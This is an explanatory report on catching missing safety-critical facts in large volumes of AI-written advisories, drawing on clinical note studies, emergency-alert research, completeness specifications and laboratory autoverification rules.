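# Checking high-volume AI advisories for missing safety information before release

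## Omissions in high-volume advisories and the limits of reading them all

An advisory, such as a flood warning or a summary of a patient's chart, is a text that a system produces to inform or guide someone's action. Software built on large language models (LLMs, AI systems that generate text) now writes many advisories, and one service can produce hundreds an hour, more than its staff can read. Some will contain false statements, and others will be accurate but still dangerous because they leave out a fact the reader needed. Very little research has studied these omissions in automated advisories as a general category. Most of the measurements come from medicine, where hospitals use LLMs to draft notes and summaries and clinicians have counted what the drafts leave out.

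### A true advisory with a fact missing

Suppose a water company's system writes this invented notice:

> Tests on Tuesday found bacteria in the Eastfield water supply. Boil tap water for one minute before drinking it or cooking with it. The next test result is due on Thursday.

The system worked from a source record (whatever material an advisory draws on), in this case the laboratory's results feed. The feed also held a nitrate reading far above the legal limit. Boiling kills bacteria but concentrates nitrate, and formula made with the boiled water can poison a young baby. The notice should have told parents to use bottled water.

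An omission is a fact that belongs in the advisory but is missing from it. The nitrate warning is also a critical fact, meaning that its absence could lead to serious harm. The company's phone number probably belongs in the notice too, but its absence wouldn't hurt anyone. The laboratory's sample number is in the feed but doesn't belong in the notice, so its absence is not an omission.

Two rates describe how well a check works, whether it is done by a person or by a detector, a program that flags advisories likely to contain an omission. The detection rate is the share of advisories with an omission that the check catches. The false-alarm rate is the share of complete advisories that it wrongly flags. If 10 of 200 advisories lack a fact, and a detector flags 7 of those 10 along with 19 of the 190 complete ones, its detection rate is 70% and its false-alarm rate is 10%. Neither rate means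 much alone, because a detector that flags every advisory has a perfect detection rate but also wrongly flags every complete one.

### Why a missing fact is hard to see

Reiter's February 2026 blog post *Dont ignore omissions!* describes a procedure for finding false statements, in which the checker splits the text into claims and tests whether each is true. The Eastfield notice passes this check because the bacteria were there, boiling does kill them, and the next result is due on Thursday. The notice doesn't mention nitrate, so none of its claims leads the checker to the nitrate reading.

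Lin, Welch and colleagues (2026), in *OmitEHR*, make the same point about hospital records, where an omission check has no fixed set of claims to verify. In their account, the checker must first decide which facts in the record matter enough to include, and then whether the text covers them. Both judgements require the record, which is usually much longer than the text. Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025), in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, had doctors compare 450 AI-written notes with the consultation transcripts they were based on. The notes averaged 29 sentences and the transcripts 110. In Lin and colleagues' data, the record of a single hospital admission is about 580 sentences long.

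Omissions are also harder to correct than false statements. *Knowledge Graph-Augmented Ambient AI for Clinical Note Generation* (2026) points out that a clinician can delete a wrong statement, but has to notice a missing one and then reconstruct it from memory. A reviewer at the water company cannot reconstruct missing laboratory results from memory, because they never saw them.

How much worse people are at catching omissions than other errors is less certain than this argument suggests. Kahl, Frieden and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, state flatly that missing information is harder to detect, but they did not measure this. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, cite an experiment with planted errors in which physicians caught omissions about as often as other mistakes.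 AI reviewers are clearly worse at catching omissions. The LLMs that Fox and colleagues tested did little better than chance on them, which the researchers explain by noting that a missing fact leaves no text to point at.

### Six hundred an hour, three reviewers

A hypothetical service writes 600 advisories an hour, and 1% of them, or six an hour, lack a critical fact. Its three reviewers each check 12 an hour against the source record, for a total of 36, or 6% of the output. All of these figures are assumptions. The reading speed is at least plausible, because 12 an hour allows five minutes for each advisory, and Kahl and colleagues cite an analysis of 100 million patient encounters in which clinicians spent a little over five minutes reviewing one chart.

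If the reviewers pick their 36 advisories an hour at random and never miss an omission, which is generous, they find 6% of the six that lack a critical fact. That is 0.36 an hour, or roughly one every three hours. The service writes 144 such advisories a day. The reviewers stop about nine, and the other 135 are released with critical omissions, called escaped omissions.

Reading every advisory at that pace would take 50 reviewers on duty at all times. If the three reviewers instead read all 600 an hour, they would have 18 seconds for each. That is enough time to read a short notice and catch a garbled sentence, but not to check the record behind it and notice the missing nitrate information. A detector alone would not solve the problem either. Even with a false-alarm rate of just 5%, it would flag about 30 complete advisories an hour, which would take up most of the 36 reviews the three can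 do in that time.

In medicine, the usual safeguard is still a person who reads every text. The Office of the Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) recommends that the province's purchasing agency require vendors of AI scribes (software that listens to a consultation and drafts the note) to add a step where users confirm that they have reviewed each note. It is reasonable to ask this of a doctor who was in the room and has one note to read per visit, but the 600-an-hour service has nobody in that position.

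### How often AI-written clinical text leaves something out

Kahl and colleagues report the most lopsided count of omissions against hallucinations (content that a model makes up). Ten physicians at UC San Diego tried a chart-summary tool inside the hospital's record system and typed comments on 147 summaries. Forty-six comments complained of missing information and five of hallucination. The doctors chose what to comment on, and nobody compared every summary with its chart, so 46 in 147 is not an omission rate and leaves out any gap the doctors didn't notice. The tool also ran on a March 2023 version of GPT-4 that could handle only about 8,000 tokens (word fragments) at once. Another 27 comments concerned technical limits like this one, which kept some notes from reaching the model. Current models take in far more text, so part of the problem comes from the tool's age.

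In *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries*, Williams, Bains and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 summarise the clinician's notes from 100 randomly chosen emergency visits. They gave every summary to two emergency-medicine residents to check against the original note. Of the 100 summaries, 47 left out something the reviewers thought relevant and 42 contained a hallucination.

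*Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) reports a lower figure from live use. Thirty-one volunteer physicians at UC Davis used an AI scribe for two months and rated 356 of its 7,545 drafts. They said that 18% of the rated drafts left out something they would have included. Asgari and colleagues tested 18 configurations of prompt and workflow under more controlled conditions, using 25 mock consultations for each. Two doctors checked every transcript for clinically relevant sentences that the note had missed.

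Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *One note in three*, ran the same 142 recorded, simulated or authored consultations through three deployed commercial scribes and got 565 notes. AI models proposed thousands of possible errors, and a panel of other AI calls then tried to refute each one. At least one error survived in 31.3% of the notes, counting errors of any kind, including invented patient names and examinations that never took place. At least one omission survived in 15.4% of the notes.

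| Study | Unit | With any omission | With a serious omission | Meaning of "serious" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Williams and colleagues | Summary | 47% | 2% | Potential for permanent harm or worse |
| Taylor and colleagues | Note | 18% | 2% | 4 or 5 on the physician's own 0–5 scale of risk |
| Fox and colleagues, scribe census | Note | 15.4% | No separate figure per note | – |
| Asgari and colleagues | Transcript sentence | 3.45% | 0.6% | Could change diagnosis or management |

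The bottom row looks the best only because Asgari and colleagues divided 1,712 omitted sentences by all 49,590 sentences in the transcripts, most of which no doctor would want in a note. That gives an omission rate of 3.45%, but the 450 notes averaged 3.8 omissions each, including 0.6 serious ones. The hallucination rate of 1.47% has a different denominator, the 12,999 sentences in the notes. The percentages therefore make omissions look a little over twice as common as hallucinations, when the raw counts are 1,712 and 191. The two denominators are easy to confuse, and *Knowledge Graph-Augmented Ambient AI for Clinical Note Generation* quotes the 3.45% as though it came from the nearly 13,000 note sentences.

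The omission rate depends just as much on how severe an omission must be to count. Of the omissions in Williams and colleagues' 100 summaries, only two could have caused permanent harm. One summary failed to mention that staff had activated the stroke protocol, and another left out a measured eye pressure. Depending on the threshold, the rate for the same summaries is 47% or 2%. The 1% assumed for the 600-an-hour service is of the same order as the lower figure, but medical summaries are weak evidence for a service that writes flood warnings. Under Asgari and colleagues' looser test, which counts any omission that could change what a doctor does, the rate would be many times higher.

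The number of omissions found also depends on what counts as absent. Clinical notes repeat information, and a fact missing from the medication list may appear in the plan. Fox and colleagues counted a fact as present if it appeared anywhere in the note. When they re-examined 40 omission candidates that their panel had rejected, they found that 10 had been rejected for that reason. Annotation schemes that tie each fact to its proper section would have kept them. The reviewers' instructions matter even more. On 115 of the notes, Fox and colleagues gave one model the same candidate errors twice, first telling it to reject any that it could defensibly reject, then telling it to keep any that a reasonable reviewer would want corrected. The share of notes with an error rose from 27.8% under the first instruction to 96.5% under the second.

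The number of omissions found also depends on how thoroughly people look. Lin and colleagues ran two search tools over the same 25 AI-written hospital summaries and showed two clinicians the ten most likely omissions each tool found per summary. On average, at least one clinician confirmed 5.6 of the ten from one tool and 3.3 from the other. A physician who comments only when they happen to notice an omission will report fewer still.

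Some published figures count faulty products rather than faulty texts. Before Ontario recommended 20 AI scribes to its doctors in 2024, evaluators tried them on simulated consultations. Canadian HR Reporter's *AI systems for Ontario doctors hallucinate* reports that auditors found 17 of the 20 missed key mental-health details in at least one of two tests, including six that missed them in both. That is alarming, but two tests per product give almost no idea how many notes in a thousand would omit such details.

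Reiter's post cites a medical safety benchmark, NOHARM, in which omissions made up 76% of the potentially seriously harmful responses. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) tested the advice of 31 LLMs on 100 real cases that primary-care doctors had sent to specialists, and scored the answers against expert ratings of 4,249 possible actions. Omissions accounted for 76.6% of severely harmful errors and 50.2% of harmful errors of all grades. The abstract gives the higher figure as a share of "errors", without specifying that they were severe.

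The 76.6% figure should be discounted somewhat. Omissions would have made up 63.9% of severe errors for a reference model that picked actions at random, so a good part of the imbalance comes from how the benchmark is built. Its automatic grader was also strict, and often scored an action as omitted when the answer only implied it. And an omission in NOHARM is a failure to recommend something, such as a test, that may not appear anywhere in the case record, whereas the Eastfield system dropped a nitrate reading that was in its feed. Still, the models' share of omissions was above the random baseline, and for nearly all of them severe harm came more often from omissions than from what they recommended.

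### Catching omissions and estimating their rate

Wu and colleagues expect health systems to move from having clinicians review every AI output to having them oversee and audit the system, because case-by-case review does not scale. Once a service stops reading every advisory, its reviewers have two jobs: to catch advisories that lack a critical fact before they go out, and to estimate how often such advisories occur so that the people in charge know whether the service is safe to run.

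In the UC Davis pilot, catching omissions and estimating their rate were separate activities. Physicians were responsible for correcting each draft before it entered the record. They made no changes to 15% of the drafts that had editing data. A survey of 356 drafts, used to estimate the rate, found seven with a serious omission. Even if the 356 had been chosen at random, that count would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 1% to 4%. The survey would have done little to protect patients, since it covered fewer than one draft in twenty.

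The 600-an-hour service faces the same choice over its 36 reads. In a random audit, reviewers read advisories selected by chance. In a day they read 864 and find about nine critical omissions, enough to estimate that the true rate is between roughly 0.5% and 1.9%, but about 135 incomplete advisories still go out. In targeted review, a detector picks the 36 advisories each hour that look most likely to be incomplete. If these include four of the hour's six incomplete advisories, the reviewers catch about eleven times as many as they would at random.

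Reviewers found omissions in four of the 36 advisories the detector flagged. That is 11%, which is nowhere near the rate in the service's whole output, and the reviewers learned nothing about the other 564. If the detector can't recognize some kind of omission, such as a missing hazard that the laboratory reported under an unfamiliar code, it never sends those advisories to a reviewer. The number of omissions caught then stays low because the detector misses them, and a manager could easily mistake that for good news. Only reviewing randomly selected advisories can expose such a gap, and advisories flagged as suspicious can't be counted in the estimate as if they had been randomly selected.

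## Defining what a complete advisory must contain

Reviewers can't catch or count omissions until someone has decided which facts an advisory must contain. A completeness specification is a written list of those facts for a given type of advisory, with the conditions under which each fact applies.

### Required, conditional and optional facts

A boil-water notice like Eastfield's must always state the affected area, the contaminant and what people should do. It needs the nitrate warning only if the laboratory feed shows nitrate above the legal limit. The laboratory's sample number is optional. Optional facts are worth listing too, because a reviewer or detector that flags every absent detail will raise many false alarms.

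Conditional facts are the hardest to write down. A person or program has to be able to check each condition against the source record, so "nitrate above the legal limit" works and "any other relevant hazard" doesn't. The condition may hold, not hold, or be impossible to check because the feed contains no nitrate reading. Software that treats a missing reading as a low one will pass a notice without a warning it may well need. The entry should therefore state what happens when the condition can't be checked. For a critical fact, the cautious choice is to hold the advisory until a person has looked at it, though delaying an urgent advisory can also do harm.

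### What an emergency alert needs

Emergency alerts are a good example because researchers have studied their contents for decades. An alert should give the hazard, place, time, protective action and sender, according to the Warning Response Model, a theory of how people come to understand, believe and act on a warning.

Jeannette Sutton, a disaster researcher at the University at Albany, has run experiments on whether these contents matter. In *The Complete Message is the Best Message*, Sutton, Olson and colleagues (2025) showed people alerts about five hazards, including blackouts and chemical releases. People who read complete alerts with standardised wording understood and believed them more, and felt more able to follow the advice, than people who read alerts written in the usual way. This was true even when the usual alert had all five contents, so completeness alone does not make a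 good alert. The experiment measured what readers reported, not what they would do in a real emergency.

In *Content Mapping*, Sutton, Walpole and colleagues removed pieces of content one at a time from messages about a wildfire and a chemical release. The effect of an omission depended on both the content and the hazard. So a specification shouldn't assume that leaving out the time matters as much for a chemical release as for a wildfire.

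Real alerts rarely have all five. In *A Decade of Wireless Emergency Alerts*, Olson, Sutton and colleagues (2023) coded 6,080 alerts that US authorities sent to mobile phones between 2012 and 2022, and found that 8.5% were complete. The sample excluded National Weather Service alerts, missing-person alerts and tests. According to slides that Olson presented under the same title, 2.9% of the 90-character alerts and 21.1% of the 360-character alerts were complete. The character limit explains some of the omissions, but nearly four in five of the longer alerts were also incomplete. In June 2026 the FCC, the US communications regulator, proposed retiring the 90-character version.

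These percentages depend on what the coders accepted. An alert got credit for time if it gave any one of several things, such as when the hazard would arrive or when the message expired. It got credit for the hazard if it named it, and only 21.9% went on to describe it. The coders were stricter about place, and grouped "in your area" with alerts that gave no location. A usable specification has to spell out such decisions. One for a flood evacuation might look like this:

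| Fact | Required | What counts as stating it |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | Always | The word "flood" or a plain equivalent, and what the water is doing |
| Place | Always | A named town, road or zone, not "your area" |
| Protective action | Always | Who should do what |
| Time | Always | When to act, when the water will arrive, or when the alert ends |
| Sender | Always | The agency's name in words |
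| Blocked escape route | If the roads feed lists a closure in the zone | The name of the road |
| Unsafe tap water | If the water company has reported contamination | An instruction not to drink it |
| River level at the gauge | May be left out | – |

In October 2026 Grist published a flood alert from a New Mexico county that began, "Breeched banks. The water is rising. EVACUATE NOW." It then named a park that was open for people, pets and RVs. Under the specification above, the alert passes on hazard and, because of "NOW", on time. It fails on sender, and it fails on place because the only location it names is the shelter. It partly fails on protective action because it doesn't specify who should evacuate.

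### What a data format can enforce

Part of a specification can be built into software. Warning systems exchange alerts in a format called the Common Alerting Protocol (CAP), which divides an alert into labelled fields. In OASIS's *Common Alerting Protocol Version 1.2* (2010), the standards body marks each field as required, conditional or optional. One conditional field is the list of recipients, which a sender must fill in if the alert is private. A program can check that rule without understanding a word of the message. The five contents of a warning get uneven treatment:

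| Content | Phone alerts stating it, 2012–2022 | Main CAP field | Status in CAP 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place | 84.4% | Area description | Required, inside an optional block |
| Hazard | 73.5% | Event | Required, inside an optional block |
| Protective action | 71.4% | Instruction | Optional free text |
| Time | 39.2% | Onset, expiry | Optional |
| Sender | 34.5% | Sender name | Optional; only a machine-readable identifier is required |

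An alert can have every required field and still lack safety information. OASIS recommends that most alerts include the block that holds the event, but a file without it is still valid. Fields can be empty unless the standard rules that out. The block must include urgency, severity and certainty, but "Unknown" is an accepted value for all three. In its guide to the format, *CAP Alert Elements*, the World Meteorological Organization directs writers to put the who, what, when and where in the description and the protective behaviour in the instructions. Both fields are optional free text, so a program that checks only the format can't detect whether that information is missing.

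Governments can tighten the standard for their own use. OASIS released a draft US profile of the previous version for review, and it made the expiration time mandatory. The federal rule on phone alerts, reproduced in FindLaw's *Message elements*, goes further and requires five elements: event type, area affected, recommended action, expiration time and sending agency. The 2012 edition of the federal code listed the same five (GPO, 2012).

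The rule was in force during the years when two thirds of the alerts in Olson and colleagues' audit named no sender. This is probably because the rule applies to the data elements in the message, while the audit measured the words shown on the phone. An alert can carry its agency's name in a field that the reader never sees. For automated advisories, the specification should apply to the text that reaches the reader, and that text should be checked even when every field is present and valid.

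### Grading severity with a written rubric

Each entry in the specification also needs a severity grade, so that reviewers know which missing facts should stop an advisory from being released. Without written rules, graders may often disagree. Fox and colleagues had this problem while building their benchmark, released in August 2026, on which LLM reviewers did little better than chance at finding omissions. They had two AI models grade 171 details from medical consultations by how much it would matter if a note got them wrong, and the models agreed on 66% of them.

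That sounds tolerable, but two graders who both use one grade often will agree often by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is the share of items on which the graders would match if each kept their usual mix of grades but assigned them at random. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance. Here the two models' kappa was 0.177, which implies chance agreement of about 59%. Their disagreement was also lopsided. One model graded 52 details as middling, and the other graded 37 of those as critical.

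Fox and colleagues then wrote a rubric with examples for each grade and a procedure to follow in order:

1. If a competent doctor reading the note might act differently because of the error, the grade is critical.
2. If the error removes a safety net or creates a latent risk, such as an unrecorded allergy, the grade is critical.
3. If the error materially weakens the note as a record, the grade is supporting.
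4. Otherwise, the grade is peripheral.

Two models using this rubric reached a kappa of 0.662, up from 0.177 for an earlier pair without it. The rubric doesn't explain the whole rise, because the graders and the items also changed. The earlier models were successive generations of one family and graded 171 matched details, while the later two came from different families and graded 683. In a closer comparison that kept the original matched-pair design and added the rubric, kappa was 0.50 to 0.56, still much higher than 0.177.

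Models can agree on a wrong grade, so clinicians checked 32 findings. An independent clinician matched the rubric grade on 9 of 12, and a physician on the research team matched it on 16 of the other 20. No disagreement exceeded one grade. The sample is small, but it gives some assurance that the grades would make sense to a doctor.

A service that borrows this rubric should change it in two places. Graders using it call an error critical if it might change what a doctor does, a much lower bar than serious harm. On the same 472 details, one model family graded 64% as critical with the rubric and 51% without it. If most facts in a specification were critical, the service would hold back far more advisories than three reviewers could read. The first step could instead depend on whether acting without the fact might seriously harm the reader, as it might if a parent mixed formula with boiled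 Eastfield water.

The other change is to take the higher grade when graders disagree, as long as reviewers can keep up. Fox and colleagues took the lower grade to avoid inflating severity in their results. Before release, though, a grade that is too low can let a dangerous advisory out, while one that is too high takes up a few minutes of a reviewer's time.

### Why past documents make a poor answer key

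A specification covers a type of advisory, but testing a detector also requires knowing which facts each source record contains and whether the advisory includes them. The usual shortcut is to compare the AI's text with one a professional wrote from the same material and count what the AI left out.

This works only if the professional's text is complete. Fox and colleagues used AI to check 98 clinician-written reference notes against transcripts of the consultations they recorded. The notes came from two public collections, PriMock57, in which UK doctors consult with actors, and ACI-Bench, which simulates US appointments. Every note differed from its transcript in at least one way that could affect a patient's care or a reader's understanding of it. PriMock57 notes averaged 10.7 such discrepancies and ACI-Bench notes averaged 7.1. More than half of the discrepancies were omissions. Others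 were errors or false certainty, as when a doctor's "I think" became a definite diagnosis.

The 100% figure depends partly on the method. A single model audited the notes under strict rules, and the PriMock57 notes are terse by design. A short note can leave out much of a conversation and still serve the next doctor well. But even if half the discrepancies were trivial, the notes would be unsafe to use as an answer key. An AI that left out an allergy the doctor had also left out would lose no marks, and one that included it might lose marks for the addition.

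Past emergency alerts would be a worse guide, since more than nine in ten of those in Olson and colleagues' audit lacked at least one of the five contents. A detector that learned from such documents what matters would also learn to accept their omissions.

### Building the fact list from the source

Fox and colleagues built their answer key from the transcripts instead. For each consultation, a model that was not given any note listed the facts a complete note should contain. Each entry held a single fact, backed by a short verbatim quotation from the transcript. Three more model calls audited the list. One checked that the transcript supported every entry, another looked for trivia and missing important facts, and the last looked for anything that could not have come from the transcript. Lists with serious problems got one revision. If the problems remained, the researchers normally dropped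 the list.

To measure how much this process misses, the researchers tested it on 30 consultations they had written themselves, along with lists of the required facts. Three of the lists it produced failed the audit. The other 27 included 646 of the 650 facts on the human lists (99.4%), plus 13 important facts missing from the human lists.

A service shouldn't expect to score 99.4% on its own data. The score excludes the three failed lists, and scripted consultations are tidier than real speech. On the PriMock57 recordings, a third of the lists initially failed the audit, partly because the model presented garbled audio as fact. Better instructions, cleaner input and a rule for deleting disputed entries cut the failures to 7%. Sensor feeds and laboratory codes will have their own faults, so each new kind of source record needs a trial like this one.

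The automatic lists were also too long, with 42 required facts per consultation compared with 24 in the human-written lists. The researchers had to separate the facts a note must include from those that only add context. Extraction shows what the source contains, but the people writing the specification still have to decide what belongs in the advisory.

Once the lists were audited, Fox and colleagues corrected the reference notes and then removed facts from them to create known omissions. Removing a fact completely was difficult because 32% of the facts they mapped in the corrected notes appeared in more than one place. Only 71 of 126 attempts passed the final checks. Many of the failed attempts left a trace of the fact elsewhere in the note, and others made the note read unnaturally. Some targets also combined several facts, such as a patient's entire surgical and medical history. The finished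 benchmark has 298 pairs of notes with and without a particular fact, and 202 pairs in which the flawed note contains added or altered content.

Because advisories can repeat a fact in several places, the specification should state whether a mention anywhere is enough or whether the fact must appear where readers look for it. It should also state when a partial mention counts. For example, "Take care with tap water" does not replace a warning against using tap water for baby formula. Entries that combine several facts are best split up, so that an advisory can't pass by covering only some of them.

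### Facts that never reached the source

All of these methods assume the source record is complete, but sometimes it isn't. Sutton asked an AI model from EM1, which makes software for emergency managers, to improve the New Mexico flood alert. The rewrite named the county and added a warning not to walk or drive through floodwater, but it dropped the detail that the park would take RVs. Anyone comparing the two texts could spot that omission, but they couldn't find out where the river had flooded or who had to leave, because the original didn't contain those facts either. The model left bracketed blanks for them, which is useful because a program can easily detect an unfilled blank and hold the alert.

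Whether a checker notices missing information can depend on which records they have. In January 2025, Los Angeles County tried to warn people near the Kenneth Fire to prepare to evacuate. Insurance Journal (2025) reports that officials coded the correct area, but the alert went to the whole county of 10 million people. According to a summary from Rep. Robert Garcia's office, the map outline of the area never reached the federal alert channel, and the county's software did not warn that it was missing. A checker would have noticed the missing outline by comparing the outgoing alert with what officials had entered, but not from the file that reached the federal channel alone, because CAP treats the outline as optional.

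The alert's wording made things worse. It warned of an evacuation "in your area", as quoted in Campus Safety's *False Los Angeles Wildfire Evacuation Warnings Spark Panic* (2025). According to the Long Beach Post, the congressional report concluded that more detail about the place or timing might have spared people elsewhere in the county. A specification that required a named place in the text, as well as the outline in the data, would have given readers a way to tell that the warning wasn't meant for them.

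When a fact never enters the system, there may be no earlier record to consult. *False Reassurance in LLM Severe-Weather Guidance* (Fadurudeen, 2026) describes a test in which some versions of a weather assistant never received the official alert, and the model had no way to tell that anything was missing. A specification therefore has to list the inputs each advisory depends on as well as the facts it must contain. For Eastfield, that means a nitrate result from the current round of tests. If none has arrived, the notice should wait until someone calls the laboratory, even if its text matches the feed.

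## Automatic release by fixed rules

Medical laboratories had more reports than people could read long before LLMs existed. Specialists traditionally checked each report before a doctor saw it. Many laboratories now use autoverification, in which a program tests each result against written rules, releases it if it passes them all, and holds it for a person if it fails any. *Designing and validating an autoverification system of biochemical test results* (Ünlü Gül, Özcan and colleagues, 2022) traces the idea to an algorithm for identifying critical results, developed more than 50 years earlier.

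Laboratory reports are mostly numbers, and the rules check mainly for wrong numbers rather than missing facts, so their error rates don't apply to flood warnings or chart summaries. The design of the rules is still useful for these advisories, and some mistakes that laboratories have made in judging whether their rules work could happen here too.

### The rules in order

Gao, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Designing and Evaluating an Autoverification RCV-Based System for Thyroid Function Profiles*, describe a fairly typical system at a Beijing hospital. It has five kinds of rule:

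1. Quality control. Staff regularly run samples whose true values they know. If the readings become unstable and staff can't correct them, the program holds patients' results.
2. Analyser messages. The program holds a result if the analyser reports a problem, such as a clotted sample or an expired reagent.
3. The patient's earlier result. If the patient had the same test in the past 60 days and the value has changed by more than normal variation would explain, the program holds the new result.
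4. Limits. Each value must fall within a range that covers 99% of the hospital's past results.
5. Consistency. Ten rules compare the hormones with each other. TSH, which the pituitary gland makes, normally falls when thyroid hormones rise, so the program holds a report in which both are high.

The third rule needs a definition of normal variation. The hospital uses this formula:

largest allowed change = 1.96 × √2 × √(A² + P²)

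A is the analyser's own variation and P is the natural variation within one person, both as percentages. The √2 accounts for variation in both the old and new results, and the 1.96 sets the limit so that chance alone would produce a larger change about 5% of the time. For TSH, A is 7.1% and P is 21.2%, which gives a limit of 62%. For free T4, a thyroid hormone, the limit is 28.8%. A single limit of 40% for both tests would raise needless alarms on TSH and leave real changes in free T4 unflagged.

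New patients have no earlier result, so the program skips the third rule for them. Other missing inputs stop the release. *Design and evaluation of a LIS-based autoverification system for coagulation assays* (Wang, Peng and colleagues, 2019) describes a system for blood-clotting tests that holds every sample if no quality-control result has arrived within 24 hours. *National recommendations of the Working Group for Post-analytics* (Rimac, Vlašić Tanasković and colleagues, 2025) advises Croatian laboratories to hold any result that lacks the patient's age or sex, and to test the program on a simulated report with one result missing. Whoever writes a completeness specification must likewise decide, for each conditional fact, whether a missing input means skipping the rule or holding the advisory.

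Consistency rules can find faults in values that look acceptable on their own. Creatinine and urea both rise when the kidneys are injured, so a low creatinine with a high urea suggests that a drug has interfered with the creatinine test (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2022, *Combined strategy of knowledge‐based rule selection and historical data percentile‐based range determination*).

Because a single failure is enough for a hold, holds add up quickly. *The effect of auto-verification on turnaround time* (Çinpolat, 2026) reports that the rules at a Turkish university hospital passed 71% of individual results but only 21% of tubes, since one tube may carry many tests. An advisory with a long specification has the same problem. If 20 independent checks each wrongly flag 5% of complete advisories, 64% of complete advisories will fail at least one. For the 600-an-hour service to hold no more than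 the 36 advisories an hour its reviewers can read, each check could wrongly flag only about 0.3%. At the Mayo Clinic, whose core laboratory tests some 8,000 specimens a day, Dr Block told Karen Titus that the general approach is to hold results where a technologist adds value.

### Kingmed's resetting count

Rules need testing too, and the Chinese laboratory company Kingmed has built this testing into its technicians' daily work. *Development and implementation of an LIS-based validation system for autoverification* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2021) describes a system with 25,487 rules that assesses 250,000 reports a day and releases about 80,000 automatically.

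Technicians first check whether each rule does what its writer intended. A new rule carries a "pending" label, and when it applies to a real report, the technician reading that report confirms or rejects the program's judgement. Nobody can edit a rule, so staff delete a rejected one and write another. Between October 2019 and January 2020, technicians tested 833 rules for 30 laboratory tests. They confirmed 782 and deleted 51 (6.1%, although Jin and colleagues print 0.06%).

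Nearly two thirds of the failures were human errors, such as typing a letter in the wrong case. A rule with that fault never raises a warning, so it looks the same as a working rule when there is nothing to flag. The technicians made 3,814 checks in all, fewer than five per rule, so they could easily have missed a fault that appears only in unusual cases.

The next step is to find missing rules. Technicians keep reading the reports that the program has passed. Each time they issue one unchanged, the counter for each test on it goes up by one. A report can be released automatically only when every test on it has reached its target, which was 3,000 for hepatitis B. If a technician corrects a passed report, the software prompts for the reason. If the reason is a faulty rule, a badly chosen limit or a missing rule, the counter for that test returns to zero and its automatic release stops.

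Six of the 30 tests needed new or changed rules at this point. Cortisol levels rise and fall during the day, but the rules didn't account for when the sample was taken. The program passed HPV results without comparing them with the patient's cervical cell sample. The hepatitis B rules didn't cover every combination of the five markers, and the limits for urea were too wide. Of the 47 reasons technicians gave for changes, 18 were a missing rule and 15 were a badly chosen limit. None was a faulty rule, which suggests the earlier checks had worked.

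Jin and colleagues put the whole process for hepatitis B at 275 hours, compared with 452 for the old manual method. Reading the 3,000 reports took 240 of the 275 hours. If 36 advisories were read each hour, the 600-an-hour service would need about three and a half days to reach 3,000. It would have to do this for each type of advisory, and every reset would add more time.

Finding no misses in 3,000 consecutive reports is decent evidence that misses are rare. If the reports are typical and the readers catch every error, the true miss rate is below about 0.1% at 95% confidence (roughly three divided by the number read). At 80,000 reports a day, that could still mean up to about 80 misses daily. The readers may also overlook errors because the screen shows a passed report in green before they judge it.

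The reset can also give false reassurance, because the count can restart any number of times. If one passed report in 1,000 is wrong, each attempt has only a 5% chance of reaching 3,000 without a correction. But if staff correct each bad report without fixing its cause, one attempt will eventually succeed by chance, so every reset has to lead to a new or better rule. Jin and colleagues' technicians are supposed to analyse the cause each time.

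Conditions also change after automatic release begins, and people then read far fewer of the passed reports. China's recommended standard calls for a yearly recheck covering at least ten working days or 5,000 reports, or both. Rimac and colleagues recommend a recheck whenever the rules or the analysers change, and a way to stop automatic release at any time.

### No complaints in 3.5 million reports

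According to Jin and colleagues, the system has automatically issued over 3.5 million reports since 2019 with no clinical complaints. At 80,000 a day, that is only about six weeks of output, so the figure presumably covers just the tests that went through the new process.

A complaint requires a doctor or patient to notice that a result is wrong, trace it to the laboratory and report it. Zero complaints therefore puts an upper limit only on the miss rate multiplied by the chance that a miss leads to a complaint. If one wrong report in ten led to a complaint, the miss rate would be below about one in 100,000. If only one in 10,000 did, as many as 30,000 of the 3.5 million reports could be wrong. Jin and colleagues do not estimate how often a wrong report leads to a complaint.

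Evidence from hospitals suggests that the share of errors that get reported may be low. In *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events*, the inspector general of the US health department (HHS OIG) followed up known cases of harm to hospital patients on Medicare. The hospitals' own reporting systems had failed to record half of them, often because staff applied a narrow definition of harm. A slightly wrong urea result is much easier to overlook than an injury to a patient in the hospital's own beds. An omission may be harder still to complain about, because Eastfield parents who never heard about the nitrate wouldn't know that the notice had left it out.

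Wang and colleagues reason similarly when they infer that their rules are at least as safe as manual checking because nobody has reported an obvious error in nearly two years, but they also have better evidence.

### How many passed results were wrong

The only way to count misses is to read reports that the program has passed. Gao and colleagues read a sample of them in a five-day trial, in which the program passed 4,540 of 5,913 specimens (76.8%). Two senior technologists reviewed a random 151 of the passes and found none that they would have held. At 95% confidence, that result is still consistent with a true miss rate as high as about 2%, or roughly 90 of the 4,540.

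In the first month of Wang and colleagues' study, the program made its decisions on separate computers while a technologist and a senior specialist checked every sample as usual. The program passed 10,828 samples, and the reviewers would have held five of them, all with signs of small clots that the analyser had not detected. A random check of 151 passed samples would have had a 93% chance of missing all five. The team added a consistency rule to catch this pattern and found no misses among the 11,257 samples passed the following month, which puts the miss rate below about 0.03%.

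Zhu and colleagues found many more wrongly passed reports. They had an expert panel judge 20,996 reports from 20 Chinese hospitals, then tested an old and a new set of rules on them. The new rules had looser limits and would have left staff with 5,117 fewer reports to read, but they wrongly passed 442 reports, up from 203 under the old rules. Zhu and colleagues call the two sets of rules comparably effective, which is hard to reconcile with a detection rate that fell from 89% to 76%.

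*Optimizing Laboratory Autoverification in Complete Blood Count Testing Using Machine Learning* (Srirujee and Chokchaipermpoonphol, 2026) evaluates a Thai hospital's rules for automatically releasing blood counts. The rules caught 89% of the counts that needed review, but about one in ten of the counts they passed should have been held. They also wrongly flagged 54% of the acceptable counts. A machine-learning model trained on the same hospital's data caught 95% of the counts that needed review and wrongly flagged 19% of the acceptable ones, so the fixed rules used the available information poorly.

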